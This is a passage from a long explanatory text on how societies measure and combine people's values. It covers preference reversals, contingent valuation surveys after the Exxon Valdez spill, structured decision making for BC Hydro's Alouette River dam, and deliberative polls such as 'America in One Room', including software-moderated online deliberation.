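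Bet P and Bet $ are each worth just under $4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A person who prefers Bet P should ask more for it. But 127 of the students, or 73%, asked more for Bet $ in every pair where they had chosen Bet P. This pattern is called *preference reversal*.

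Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted these reversals. They argued that a seller starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough, so a $16 prize raises the price. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. Indifference does not seem to explain the reversals, because students rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as those they kept.

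Carelessness about imaginary money does not explain the reversals either. In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real winnings and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still put the higher price on Bet $ in 56% of the cases where they had chosen Bet P. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

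The bets in each pair were deliberately close in value, so these results do not show that people would reverse a preference between a clean coast and an oiled one. They do show that people can rank two options differently when they price them than when they choose between them. If residents chose a library over a pool but named a higher price for the pool, a council would have no neutral third question to settle which they preferred.

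### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon hired its own economists, one of whom had read in a newspaper that more birds died by landing in ponds of waste oil in the central United States than the *Exxon Valdez* had killed. Desvousges and colleagues then asked three separate samples what they would pay to prevent such deaths. They told one sample that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The three groups gave essentially the same answer, although Desvousges had expected the method to pass such a simple test.

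This is called *insensitivity to scope*, meaning that the sum people offer hardly changes with the amount of good it would do. Critics say people are paying for a "warm glow", the feeling of having supported a good cause, which they get as much from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000.

The survey's wording may also explain the result. Respondents read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%". Anyone who cared about the species' survival could reasonably have treated both as small. Boyle, who worked on the study, also points out that each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can compare a small packet with a large one. Arrow and colleagues considered showing every respondent several numbers but rejected the idea, because people would then raise their offers just to look consistent.

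I would not be surprising if both explanations were partly right.

The Alaskan survey described only one size of spill, so it could not settle whether people would pay more to prevent a larger one. Carson and colleagues found that people who expected a much worse spill than the last one were willing to pay more, and that people who doubted the escort ships would work were willing to pay less. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because people who care more about the coast may also be quicker to expect a severe spill.

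### The panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency writing the rules for oil-spill claims, asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on such surveys. Solow and another panel member, Howard Schuman, had advised the Alaskan team, and Desvousges recalls that while he was working for Exxon, he discussed the economics of the spill with Arrow.

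Arrow and colleagues put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. The table lists their main conditions alongside the record of the Alaskan survey, which took place two years before the panel reported.

| Condition | Fault it guards against | The Alaskan survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, high response, preferably interviews in person | Hearing only from people who care about the issue | Interviews in person, 75.2% response |
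| A vote on paying a stated price | Strategic exaggeration | Met, though with a second price |
| Reminders of undamaged alternatives and other uses for the money | Spending as if there were no budget | Gave the size of each bird population before the spill and mentioned other uses for the money |
| Checks that people understood and believed the scenario | Answers to a different question | Many checks, but too few on the recovery period, in the panel's view |
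| Samples taken at different times | Passing moods | Similar results over a year in two Ohio cities, and nationally two years later |
| Adequate response to the scale of the damage | Warm glow | No direct test |

The panel also wanted surveys to include an explicit option not to answer and a question asking people why they voted that way. It would call a survey unreliable if it failed badly on response rate, scope, respondents' understanding or their belief in the recovery, or if respondents did not explain their votes by referring to cost or value. It concluded that studies that met its conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". Judges and juries would then hear arguments for a higher or lower figure.

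New samples of respondents who heard the same script gave almost the same distribution of answers. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that individuals had settled values, since people who construct their answers from the same materials may well construct similar ones.

### Hopeless or unfinished

Hausman had doubted the method since the early 1990s, and he went further in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). He argues there that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", and he considers scope the problem that better design is least likely to fix. Until researchers solve the method's long-standing problems, he would give its results "zero weight in public decision-making". He would instead leave the decision to Congress, or have trustees work out what it would cost to restore the damaged habitat.

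Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, reply that Hausman reviewed the evidence selectively. They claim only that the debate over the method is still open. Carson and colleagues had already challenged the alternative. Trustees cannot restore a dead bird population for the years it is missing, so they have to offer a substitute, such as protected land elsewhere. To decide how much land is enough, they need to know how much the public valued what it lost. If they count passive use value as zero, a company can damage a remote wilderness almost free of charge.

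Giving these surveys zero weight is a strong conclusion to draw from evidence of bias, although Hausman is right that a precise-looking number can be worse than admitting ignorance. A survey that overstates payments by a third still distinguishes a loss that people would pay billions to avoid from one they would ignore. Insensitivity to scope is a more serious problem, because a court needs to know whether this spill was worse than another. Better survey design has only partly fixed that problem so far. Boyle reports that the results of *choice experiments*, in which people compare several options with different features and prices, are more sensitive to scope but may overstate payments more.

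Economists used the method again after the much larger Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Richard Bishop and colleagues published a national valuation of the damage in *Science* in 2017. The team included both Carson and Boyle, who had worked on opposite sides after the *Exxon Valdez*.

### What a vote against the ships means

Some of the people who voted against the escort ships cared a good deal about the coast. About 18% of respondents protested, without prompting, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay the whole cost, and these respondents were willing to pay much less than similar people who did not protest. Others doubted that the ships would work. Votes on whether to pay a given price therefore reflect people's beliefs and judgements of fairness as well as what they want, as votes in an ordinary election do.

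Carson and colleagues tried to separate these statistically. They estimated that the median would have risen from $30 to $42 if everyone had believed the ships would be fully effective, and to $37 without the protests. Adjusting for both, and for mistaken ideas about the size of the next spill, gave $48. These are estimates of what people would have said with different beliefs, and nobody asked the respondents whether they accepted the adjusted figures.

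Richer households were willing to pay more, so a total in dollars gives their wishes extra weight. A family that can't afford $60 will appear to care less about the Sound than one that can, even if both care equally.

The survey is good evidence that about half of American households would have said yes to a tax of around $30 for these ships, after hearing a careful account of what the ships would do. That is useful to a government deciding whether to run them. The Coast Guard later introduced a similar programme, and an escort ship pushed clear a tanker that lost its steering about 100 feet from the rocks. The survey is much weaker evidence of what the coast was worth, because the median, the mean and the adjustments give different totals, and a different first price might have changed the answers. Because people may construct their values during the interview anyway, some researchers propose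 helping them do so openly, one objective at a time, before asking for a price.

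## Setting out objectives and trade-offs: the Alouette River plan

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) made an early case for this approach in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. They argued that values should be constructed carefully and in a way that leaves a record others can check. Asking people a single question about price achieves neither. In one experiment they cite, people rated a death from alcohol about nine-tenths as serious as a standard loss to society, whether researchers set that loss at $1 million or $10,000.

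In their alternative, an analyst asks people with different stakes in a decision what matters to them, has them judge each of those things separately, and then combines the judgements by a stated rule. This takes so long that Gregory and colleagues expected to work with fewer than 100 people, in small groups, far fewer than the Alaskan survey reached. They gave up a random sample to get more thought from each person. People who weren't invited therefore depend on the organisers having chosen someone with similar concerns.

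A few years later, a committee in British Columbia used similar methods to decide how a dam should release water.

### A dam licensed only for power

The Alouette River runs through Maple Ridge, about an hour's drive from Vancouver. In the 1920s a power company dammed it and dug a tunnel through a mountain to carry the water to a generating station on the neighbouring Stave reservoir. Floods below the dam became less frequent, and people built on the floodplain, although the company's licence covered only electricity and did not require flood control. The dam also cut salmon off from the lake where they used to spawn.

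The committee met in 1996 to negotiate a plan with the dam's owner, the public utility BC Hydro. Geoff Clayton, a former president of the Alouette River Management Society, described the talks in *Alouette dam not for flood control*, a letter to the local newspaper, The News. He counted 15 meetings and 22 representatives, who came from his society, the city, the Katzie First Nation, the provincial parks service and environment ministry, the federal fisheries department, and riverside landowners. BC Hydro's senior staff told the committee that running the reservoir for a single interest, such as fish or flood control, would cost every electricity customer in the province.

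*Democratizing Risk Management* (McDaniels, Gregory and Fields, 1999) presents the result as a success. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) reports that the committee of 20 began in discord but ended with a consensus recommendation to the provincial regulator on water flows and how to manage them.

### From positions to objectives

The committee's approach, now called *structured decision making*, has five steps: define the problem, set objectives and ways of measuring them, create alternatives, estimate their consequences, and make the trade-offs explicit.

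Setting objectives requires people to separate ends from means. People value an end for its own sake and a means for what it brings about, so an analyst keeps asking why something matters until the person can give no further reason. The Alouette committee settled on five objectives: avoid flood damage, promote recreation, promote the health and productivity of the river, avoid extra costs to the province's residents, and promote flexibility and learning. "More water in the river" is not on the list because it is a means to several of these. Learning is arguably a means too, since most people want to study a river to manage it better, but listing it separately proved useful.

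The same kind of questioning helped on the Puntledge, another BC Hydro river. *Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making*, a 2009 case study of BC Hydro, describes a kayakers' representative who insisted on more water. Discussion and a trial of different flows showed that many flows gave good kayaking and that the highest ones spoiled it for novices. The kayakers mainly needed some water in daylight from Friday to Sunday, with enough notice to plan a trip. BC Hydro wanted to keep water for its turbines, but it also had to release some before storms to prevent flooding. It agreed to announce those releases beforehand and to move as much of the flow as it could to daylight hours on weekends. The case study reports that this did not reduce electricity generation.

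*Value-focused thinking* means starting from what people want and then designing options to provide it. A council that begins with a list of options, such as a pool, a library and a bus line, has skipped the step of working out what people want.

### Measures, alternatives and consequences

Each objective needs a measure. Money is a natural measure of cost, but river health has no obvious unit, so the group may have to construct a scale. One of Gregory's example scales has four levels. At the best level, the river loses no salmon spawning area and gains conifers along its banks. At the worst, it loses more than 50 acres of spawning area and over a tenth of the land along its banks.

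A disputed measure can prevent agreement. BC Hydro later ran similar processes at its other dams, and all but one ended in consensus. The exception was the Cheakamus River, where half the committee rejected the measures for fish because they undervalued side channels that engineers had built as habitat.

The next step is to invent alternatives and predict how each would perform. On the Alouette, modellers simulated past storms with the reservoir at different levels during the months when floods were likely, to see how often the river would flood. The committee used these results to agree on summer and winter levels.

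A *consequence table* puts such predictions side by side. BC Hydro's case study includes this sample, which compares three options for a project with a power line:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net present value | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 | $850,000 |
| Wetland disturbed | 10 ha | 6 ha | 4 ha |
| Risk of soil contamination | Medium | Medium | High |
| Line near tall trees | 14 km | 16 km | 22 km |

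Option B is better than Option A except that it has 2 km more line near tall trees, which makes the supply less reliable. The group can settle this comparison with a technique called *even swaps*. Suppose the group would give up $100,000 to avoid those 2 km. Option B is then as good as a hypothetical option worth $1,150,000 with 14 km of line near trees. That option is better than Option A on money and wetland and equal on everything else, so the group can drop Option A without deciding how much a hectare of wetland is worth. Choosing between B and C is harder, because C saves 2 hectares of wetland but is worse on every other measure.

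### Weighing three objectives

*Swing weighting* is a way to make choices like that one by judging how much each improvement matters compared with the others. In this invented example, a committee has narrowed its options to two plans for a dam. The "worst" and "best" columns show the range across all the plans it considered.

| Objective | Worst | Best | High-flow plan | Low-flow plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
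| Young salmon leaving the river each year | 20,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of a flood each year | 10% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Value of electricity lost each year | $2.0m | $0 | $1.6m | $0.4m |

The analyst first scores each plan on each objective, from 0 at the worst end of the range to 100 at the best. The high-flow plan gets 75 for salmon, because 50,000 is three-quarters of the way from 20,000 to 60,000. It gets 50 for floods and 20 for electricity. The low-flow plan gets 25 for salmon, 75 for floods and 80 for electricity.

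A committee member then imagines a plan with the worst result on all three objectives. If she could swing just one of them to its best result, which would it be? She picks salmon, which gets 100 points. She considers the swing in flood risk 60% as valuable and the swing in electricity 40% as valuable, so they get 60 and 40 points. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The plans' total scores are:

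High-flow: (0.5 × 75) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.2 × 20) = 56.5

Low-flow: (0.5 × 25) + (0.3 × 75) + (0.2 × 80) = 51.0

The high-flow plan wins. If she gives electricity 70 points instead of 40 and keeps the other points the same, the weights become about 0.43, 0.26 and 0.30, and the low-flow plan wins by 54.8 to 51.7. The ranking reverses when electricity gets a little over 58 points.

Knowing this threshold can help the committee avoid an unnecessary argument. If two members agree on the other points but one gives electricity 30 and the other 50, they still prefer the same plan and do not need to settle the difference.

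Members can also check the prices their weights imply. In the original calculation, one point of total score is worth either 800 young salmon or $100,000 of electricity, so our committee member values each young salmon at $125. If that seems absurd to her, she should revise her weights. Gregory and colleagues recommend frequent checks of this kind. For example, someone who says that one swing is worth twice as much as a second swing, and that the second is worth four times as much as a third, should agree that the first is worth eight times as much as the third.

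Adding up the scores makes sense only if the value of improving one objective does not depend on how well the others are met. If residents cared about extra salmon only when the river was safe enough to fish, for instance, the analyst would need a more complicated formula.

### Evidence from patients

Nobody can rerun the Alouette decision without the method to see what difference it made. The evidence is better in medicine, where researchers can randomly assign patients to receive help with a decision. *Patient decision aids* are booklets, videos or websites for people choosing a treatment or a screening test. They explain the options and their likely benefits and harms, and help patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them.

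Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published an updated review of randomised trials of decision aids in 2024. It found high-certainty evidence that the aids improve patients' knowledge compared with usual care, and moderate-certainty evidence that they help more patients make informed choices that match their values. "Moderate certainty" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different.

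The finding on knowledge is the easier one to apply to groups, because a clear account of the options should help a committee member just as it helps a patient. But the benefit may be smaller in a meeting, since Gregory cites research showing that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect facts that only one or two members have.

The match between values and choices is harder to apply to group decisions. Unlike a patient, a committee needs an option that people with different values can accept, and its members may exaggerate the weight they give some objectives to get their way. Even for individuals, a good match may arise partly because the aid shaped their values as well as their choice.

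The process can also be unpleasant. Gregory describes experiments with two groups of about fifty adults, in which those who received fuller information about values and trade-offs reported more stress. Facing a real conflict may well be more stressful than overlooking it, so this doesn't show that they decided badly.

### Who sets the scales

An analyst can influence the result through the choice of which plans to include. Suppose the analyst in the dam example had included a wasteful plan that lost $4 million of electricity a year. That would double the swing from worst to best, so electricity should get 80 points instead of 40. But a member who thinks of electricity as "a bit less than half as important as salmon" may still write 40. She would then be unknowingly halving the value she puts on each dollar, and the high-flow plan's lead would grow from 5.5 points to 11.5.

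Gregory and colleagues concede that every method of eliciting values affects those values, including theirs. But they argue that structured decision making records each step, so a critic can find the range or weight that produced the result and try another. This is an advantage over a single stated price, but only for people who can access and understand the record. Jim Vanderwal interviewed participants in the Alouette process for a 1999 thesis, *Negotiating restoration*. He praised the sharing of information and the range of people involved, but found resistance to involving the public in technical studies. He also criticised the process for being insensitive to cultural differences, overlooking existing community organisations and having few ways to answer to the wider public.

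The rules for reaching agreement can also give committee members a reason to accept a compromise they dislike. Under the province's later *Water Use Plan Guidelines*, the dam's operator chooses which plan to propose if a committee fails to reach consensus, though the report must record the disagreements. Gregory, McDaniels and Fields (2001) argue in *Decision Aiding, Not Dispute Resolution* that seeking consensus can lead to worse policies, and that a committee's main job should be to give decision-makers insight. On that view, a clear account of why members disagree can be more useful than unanimous support for a vague plan.

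### Values that resist a price

Some people reject weighting altogether. The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term *protected values* for values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. These values are often rules about actions, so the amount of harm may make little difference. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong, for example, may regard one as being as bad as a hundred. Swing weighting can't represent this well, because any finite weight implies that enough money would justify breaking the rule, and an infinite weight makes every other objective irrelevant.

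A refusal to make trade-offs does not always reflect a protected value, however. In a plan to clean up Tillamook Bay in Oregon, many residents at first refused to consider trade-offs, and some refused to take part at all. Gregory's team gave them a workbook that showed how each option would affect the things they cared about and let them explain their votes in their own words. Most then agreed to participate. Several said they had been objecting to a process that left out their concerns.

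Constructed measures can help in such cases. When officials in Washington state were comparing sites for hazardous waste, a local Indian Nation agreed to use distance from known sacred sites as one measure of whether its culture would survive. Nobody thought the measure captured the whole culture, but it kept cultural survival in the comparison. If some people still refuse, the group can treat the value as a limit, rule out every plan that crosses it, and weigh the rest. This respects the refusal, but it may rule out every plan, and the group still has to decide whose limits count.

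### What the river plan left open

The committee deliberately left some questions open. Learning was one of its objectives, so the plan included studies of how the new flows affected the river, and a council of community and government representatives to act on the findings. BC Hydro and its partners later revised the plan, and the regulator ordered seven further studies. In *Alouette Water Use Plan Monitoring Program Synthesis Report*, a draft for BC Hydro, Leake and Hall (2019) found that numbers of young salmon leaving the river were stable or rising. They also found that an extra burst of water in mid-June, meant to encourage more of them to leave the reservoir, made no difference.

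Flooding remains a risk. Clayton says the agreed reservoir levels were a great improvement but not perfect, and that the city understood in 1996 that more building on the floodplain was dangerous.

The hardest unresolved question is whether salmon should be able to swim past the dam. The Katzie First Nation wants more water in the river and a fish ladder. Rick Bailey, a Katzie councillor, told The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, "We call the salmon part of our family". A table that counts salmon alongside dollars may not reflect that relationship, although the nation does negotiate with BC Hydro and works with it to restore habitat. BC Hydro says that a traditional ladder may not be feasible at such a high dam and has proposed a hatchery instead. For now, it catches returning sockeye salmon and trucks them around the dam. The number has ranged from zero to 103 a year. The Katzie sued in 2022,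 alleging that BC Hydro had broken agreements to reduce the dam's effects, and later paused the case to negotiate.

According to BC Hydro's *Alouette Water Use Plan* page, a new committee of First Nations, regulators, local government and others reached consensus on further changes in January 2025, and BC Hydro applied for approval that December. It expects the changes, together with a new outlet, to raise the average flow into the river below the dam by about 40%. It could not estimate when it might find a way for fish to pass the dam.

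## Deliberative polls and a citizens' jury: what informed discussion changes

The Alouette committee had 15 meetings to think, but its members were there because they already had a stake in the river. A random sample would have included people who had never thought about it, and an ordinary survey would have asked for their views before they could learn more. *Deliberative polling*, which the political scientist James Fishkin has organised since the 1990s, brings a random sample together and gives them some of the information and time that a committee gets. Its aim is to find out what the public would think about an issue under good conditions for considering it. Fishkin tries to create in practice the kind of conditions that Harsanyi and Brandt had to imagine.

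### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called "America in One Room". Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe how it worked:

1. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of voters from its national panel.
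2. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").
3. They received a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked it.
4. They discussed the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13, with moderators who had learned to give no hint of their own opinions.
5. Each group agreed on questions, which its members put to panels of competing experts in front of everyone.
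6. Before going home, the voters answered the same survey again in confidence.
7. A control group of 844 people from the same panel answered both surveys, without the briefing or the discussions.

Nobody asked the groups to reach agreement, and the moderators never called for a show of hands.

The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people were answering the same questions twice. For example, Democrats rated their feelings towards Republicans on a "thermometer" from cold to warm. Their average rating rose by 13.07 points among participants and fell by 0.69 in the control group. The estimated effect of the weekend is the difference, 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points. Republicans warmed to Democrats by a similar amount.

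Opinions on policy moved too. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply.

| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
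| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Some of these shifts were very large for one weekend. Republican support for the first proposal fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The Green New Deal was one of the exceptions, because support fell in both parties but fell more among Republicans.

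Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Part of this is because someone at the end of the scale can only move towards the middle, so any change looks like moderation. But on every proposal, these participants moved significantly more than the control group's most extreme voters, who faced the same limit.

Some of Fishkin's earlier polls, unlike the one in Dallas, had a sponsor with a decision to make. In the late 1990s, electric utilities in Texas used them to ask customers how to meet future demand for power. After deliberating, customers were more willing to pay extra each month for renewable energy. In the first of these polls, they also came to prefer energy efficiency to renewables as the first step, which a survey on willingness to pay for wind farms would not have shown. The utilities later invested in wind power.

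### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of the Dallas participants and the control group. By July 2020 the participants' policy views had moved much of the way back to where they started, and the difference from the control group had more or less disappeared.

The follow-up argues that this reversion does not matter for a public consultation, which needs people's views while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news. That is a fair answer if the decision is due next month, but a council about to build a swimming pool that will last for forty years would want to know why opinions reverted. The participants may have forgotten things that should still count, or the unusual company of that weekend may have produced opinions that they could not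 hold anywhere else.

Voting intentions still differed in October 2020, when Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening": participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and felt that their own opinions were worth hearing. Yet they estimate that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people near the middle of the policy scale. The 24-point difference in Biden's lead is equivalent to roughly 12 points in his share of the vote, so most of it remains unexplained.

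The two groups may also have differed from the start, because only the participants had agreed to give up a weekend. But they began with similar opinions of people who disagreed with them, and did similarly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge.

### Software in the moderator's chair

Flights, hotel rooms and trained moderators make events like the one in Dallas expensive. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, described in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), uses video calls moderated by software instead. Participants, ideally in groups of 8 to 15, join a visible queue to speak. The software limits the length of each turn and privately prompts people who have been quiet, sometimes suggesting an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected. Participants vote on when to move to the next topic.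 The software has no voice or character, and it passes reports of abuse to a human supervisor.

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A second randomised trial in Nepal, with sound but no video, mostly found the same. These results suggest that human moderators contribute little to the shifts, and that polls could be run more cheaply without them.

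In November 2025, Stanford ran two polls in the United States and India that are among the newest with published results. One asked 503 people about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before finalising anything.

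The other poll was about wearable devices with AI, such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that support in both countries was strongest for giving users control over when a device captures data. Americans preferred to let individuals decide about using wearables in public, while Indians leaned slightly towards government rules.

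Meta, which sells smart glasses, was a partner in both polls. Outside organisations vetted the briefing on AI agents, which helps limit Meta's influence, but a sponsor can also influence a poll through the questions it wants answered. Both announcements describe what participants thought but don't give figures for how much their views changed, so they support the case for deliberation less than the Dallas results do.

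### Reading, thinking or talking

The control group in Dallas had neither the briefing nor the discussions, so comparing it with the participants can't show which of the two changed people's minds. The political scientists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate the two effects in a study published in 2003. They followed a *citizens' jury*, a small panel of ordinary people who hear witnesses and then try to agree on a recommendation. The jury considered options for the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through coastal rainforest in Queensland, Australia, ranging from upgrading the road to closing it.

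Goodin and Niemeyer recorded the jurors' views at the start, again after they had visited the area and heard the evidence, and again after they had discussed it among themselves. Most of the change in views happened before the formal discussion began. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads, as they take in information and imagine how others see the matter.

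These findings come from one jury considering one road. Citizens' juries seldom have more than two dozen members, so a few unusual people could have produced the whole pattern. Discussion also came last, after the evidence had already had its effect. But discussion may have had an effect before anyone spoke, if expecting to explain themselves to eleven strangers made jurors read more carefully.

Evidence from larger polls is mixed. Fishkin and colleagues cite two studies in which people who received only the information barely changed their opinions. But in 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, and there the discussion barely changed the overall balance. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among panel members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% before any information, 59.3%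 after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session together. These totals leave out people who were still undecided and can hide people who switched sides.

The findings are compatible if people think hard about what they read only when they have a reason to, such as an upcoming discussion. Some researchers now try to prompt that thinking directly, as in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), where participants used an AI system to prepare for a discussion.

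What people hear in a discussion may still affect how their opinions change. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from an online poll of 617 people in 116 groups. Groups whose speakers expressed more support for a proposal moved further towards it afterwards, and so did members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons. Raising points that nobody had made before had no comparable effect.

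This poll had no control group, and the link may not be causal. If it is, Joan's considered view of the bus line would depend partly on which room she was sent to. Averaging over 116 rooms would largely remove that luck from the poll's result, but not from each participant's own opinion.

### How a shared dimension ends a cycle

Discussion can be useful even when people go on disagreeing. Ann, Bill and Carol each had a clear ranking of the town's three projects, but their majority votes formed a cycle, with each project losing to one of the others. Suppose they talk and decide that the real issue is how much to spend. The library is the cheapest to run, the pool is in the middle and the bus line costs the most.

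Ann wants to spend a moderate amount and Carol wants to spend a lot, which fits their existing rankings. Bill wants to spend as little as possible. He had ranked the library first and the pool last, but he now sees that it makes no sense for him to rank the pool below the more expensive bus, so he swaps the pool and the bus.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Pool | Library | Bus |
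| Bill | Library | Pool | Bus |
| Carol | Bus | Pool | Library |

The pool now beats the library with the votes of Ann and Carol, and the bus with the votes of Ann and Bill. The cycle is gone, even though all three still have different first choices.

Rankings like these are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Three options meet this condition if nobody ranks the middle one last. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting on such rankings produces a winner, which is the favourite of the voter in the middle (here, Ann).

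In a 2013 paper, Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in deliberative polls. They found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and measured the share it fitted. In the example above, that share rises from two-thirds to the whole group. In the polls it generally rose after deliberation, and not simply because people had come to agree on what to do. This happened particularly on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

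But the choice of line can also determine the winner. Suppose the briefing had framed the decision around who benefits, with the pool serving the town centre, the bus serving the estate at the edge, and the library somewhere between. Bill's original ranking fits this line, but Carol's does not. If she moves the library up to second place, it beats the pool with the votes of Bill and Carol, and the bus with the votes of Ann and Bill. The same three people, with the same first choices, now choose the library. Both briefings could contain only true statements and give equal space to the arguments for and against every project, so checking a briefing for balance has to include checking what it presents the decision as being about.

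### Like-minded groups and loud voices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more pessimistic about discussion. He argues that when like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which he calls the "law of group polarization". He attributes this to people hearing mostly arguments for their own side and adjusting their opinions to match those around them. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change, with separate groups for each city. The groups in each city moved further towards their own side.

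Fishkin and colleagues answer that the design of a deliberative poll weakens both causes of polarisation. Random assignment and the briefing expose participants to opposing arguments, and confidential surveys remove much of the pressure to conform. Sunstein's groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people, so the two results are compatible. A review of eighty studies, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that about half reported more polarisation after deliberation and half reported less.

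Mixed groups could still follow whoever talks most confidently. Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues tested for this in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), using small groups from many deliberative polls. They checked whether members' views became more alike, whether groups moved further towards the side they started on, and whether they moved towards the views of men or of richer and better-educated members. None of these happened strongly or routinely.

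That is reassuring about deliberative polls in general, although it comes from researchers who run them. An average close to zero can hide opposite effects in different groups, as when a retired lawyer wins everybody over in one group and turns everybody against him in another. Sex, income and education are also only rough guides to who dominated a conversation. The Stanford platform limits speakers to 45 seconds when others are waiting, which shares out speaking time but cannot make people equally persuasive.

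Goyal and colleagues tried another way to distinguish conformity from reconsideration. They asked whether people kept their places relative to each other, using a measure called *Kendall's τ* (tau). Take every possible pair of participants, count the pairs who stay in the same order and those who swap, and calculate

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

In this invented example, four residents rate the bus line from 0 to 10.

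| | Before | After, case 1 | After, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Resident B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Resident C | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Resident D | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The final ratings are the same four numbers in both cases, so a measure of spread gives the same value for both. In case 1, everyone has drifted towards the middle and all six pairs keep their order, which gives τ = 1. In case 2, three pairs keep their order and three swap, which gives τ = 0.

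The team applied this to two international polls on the Stanford platform, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. τ was lower among participants than in the control groups on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Opinions in the control groups consistently converged, while participants' opinions converged on some questions and diverged on others, so deliberation evidently did more than move everyone towards the centre. But tired people answering at random would also lower τ, so the reshuffling is only suggestive evidence that participants reconsidered their views.

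### Fishkin's trilemma

A deliberative poll involves a few hundred people, and everyone else keeps the opinions they had. Fishkin himself describes this as part of a *trilemma*. Ideally, a democracy would count everyone's views equally, involve as many people as possible, and have them think carefully about the issues, but achieving any two tends to undermine the third.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each combination. A mass vote is equal and open to all, but many voters will have thought little about the question. An online forum is open to all and allows discussion, but organised interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll combines discussion with equality, because participants are chosen at random and their final answers count equally. However, it leaves out almost everybody.

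A town that wanted all 12,000 of its adults to deliberate in groups of 12 would need 1,000 groups, and few towns could find 1,000 trained moderators. An automated moderator makes the groups affordable, but people still need time to take part, and Gelauff and colleagues expect attendance to remain difficult. They also note that some people have no quiet room to call from or struggle with the technology. If the town invites everybody and 2,000 people turn up, it will have more participants than in any random sample it could afford, but the result will give extra weight to residents with time to spare.

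## AI interviews that help people form a view before they meet

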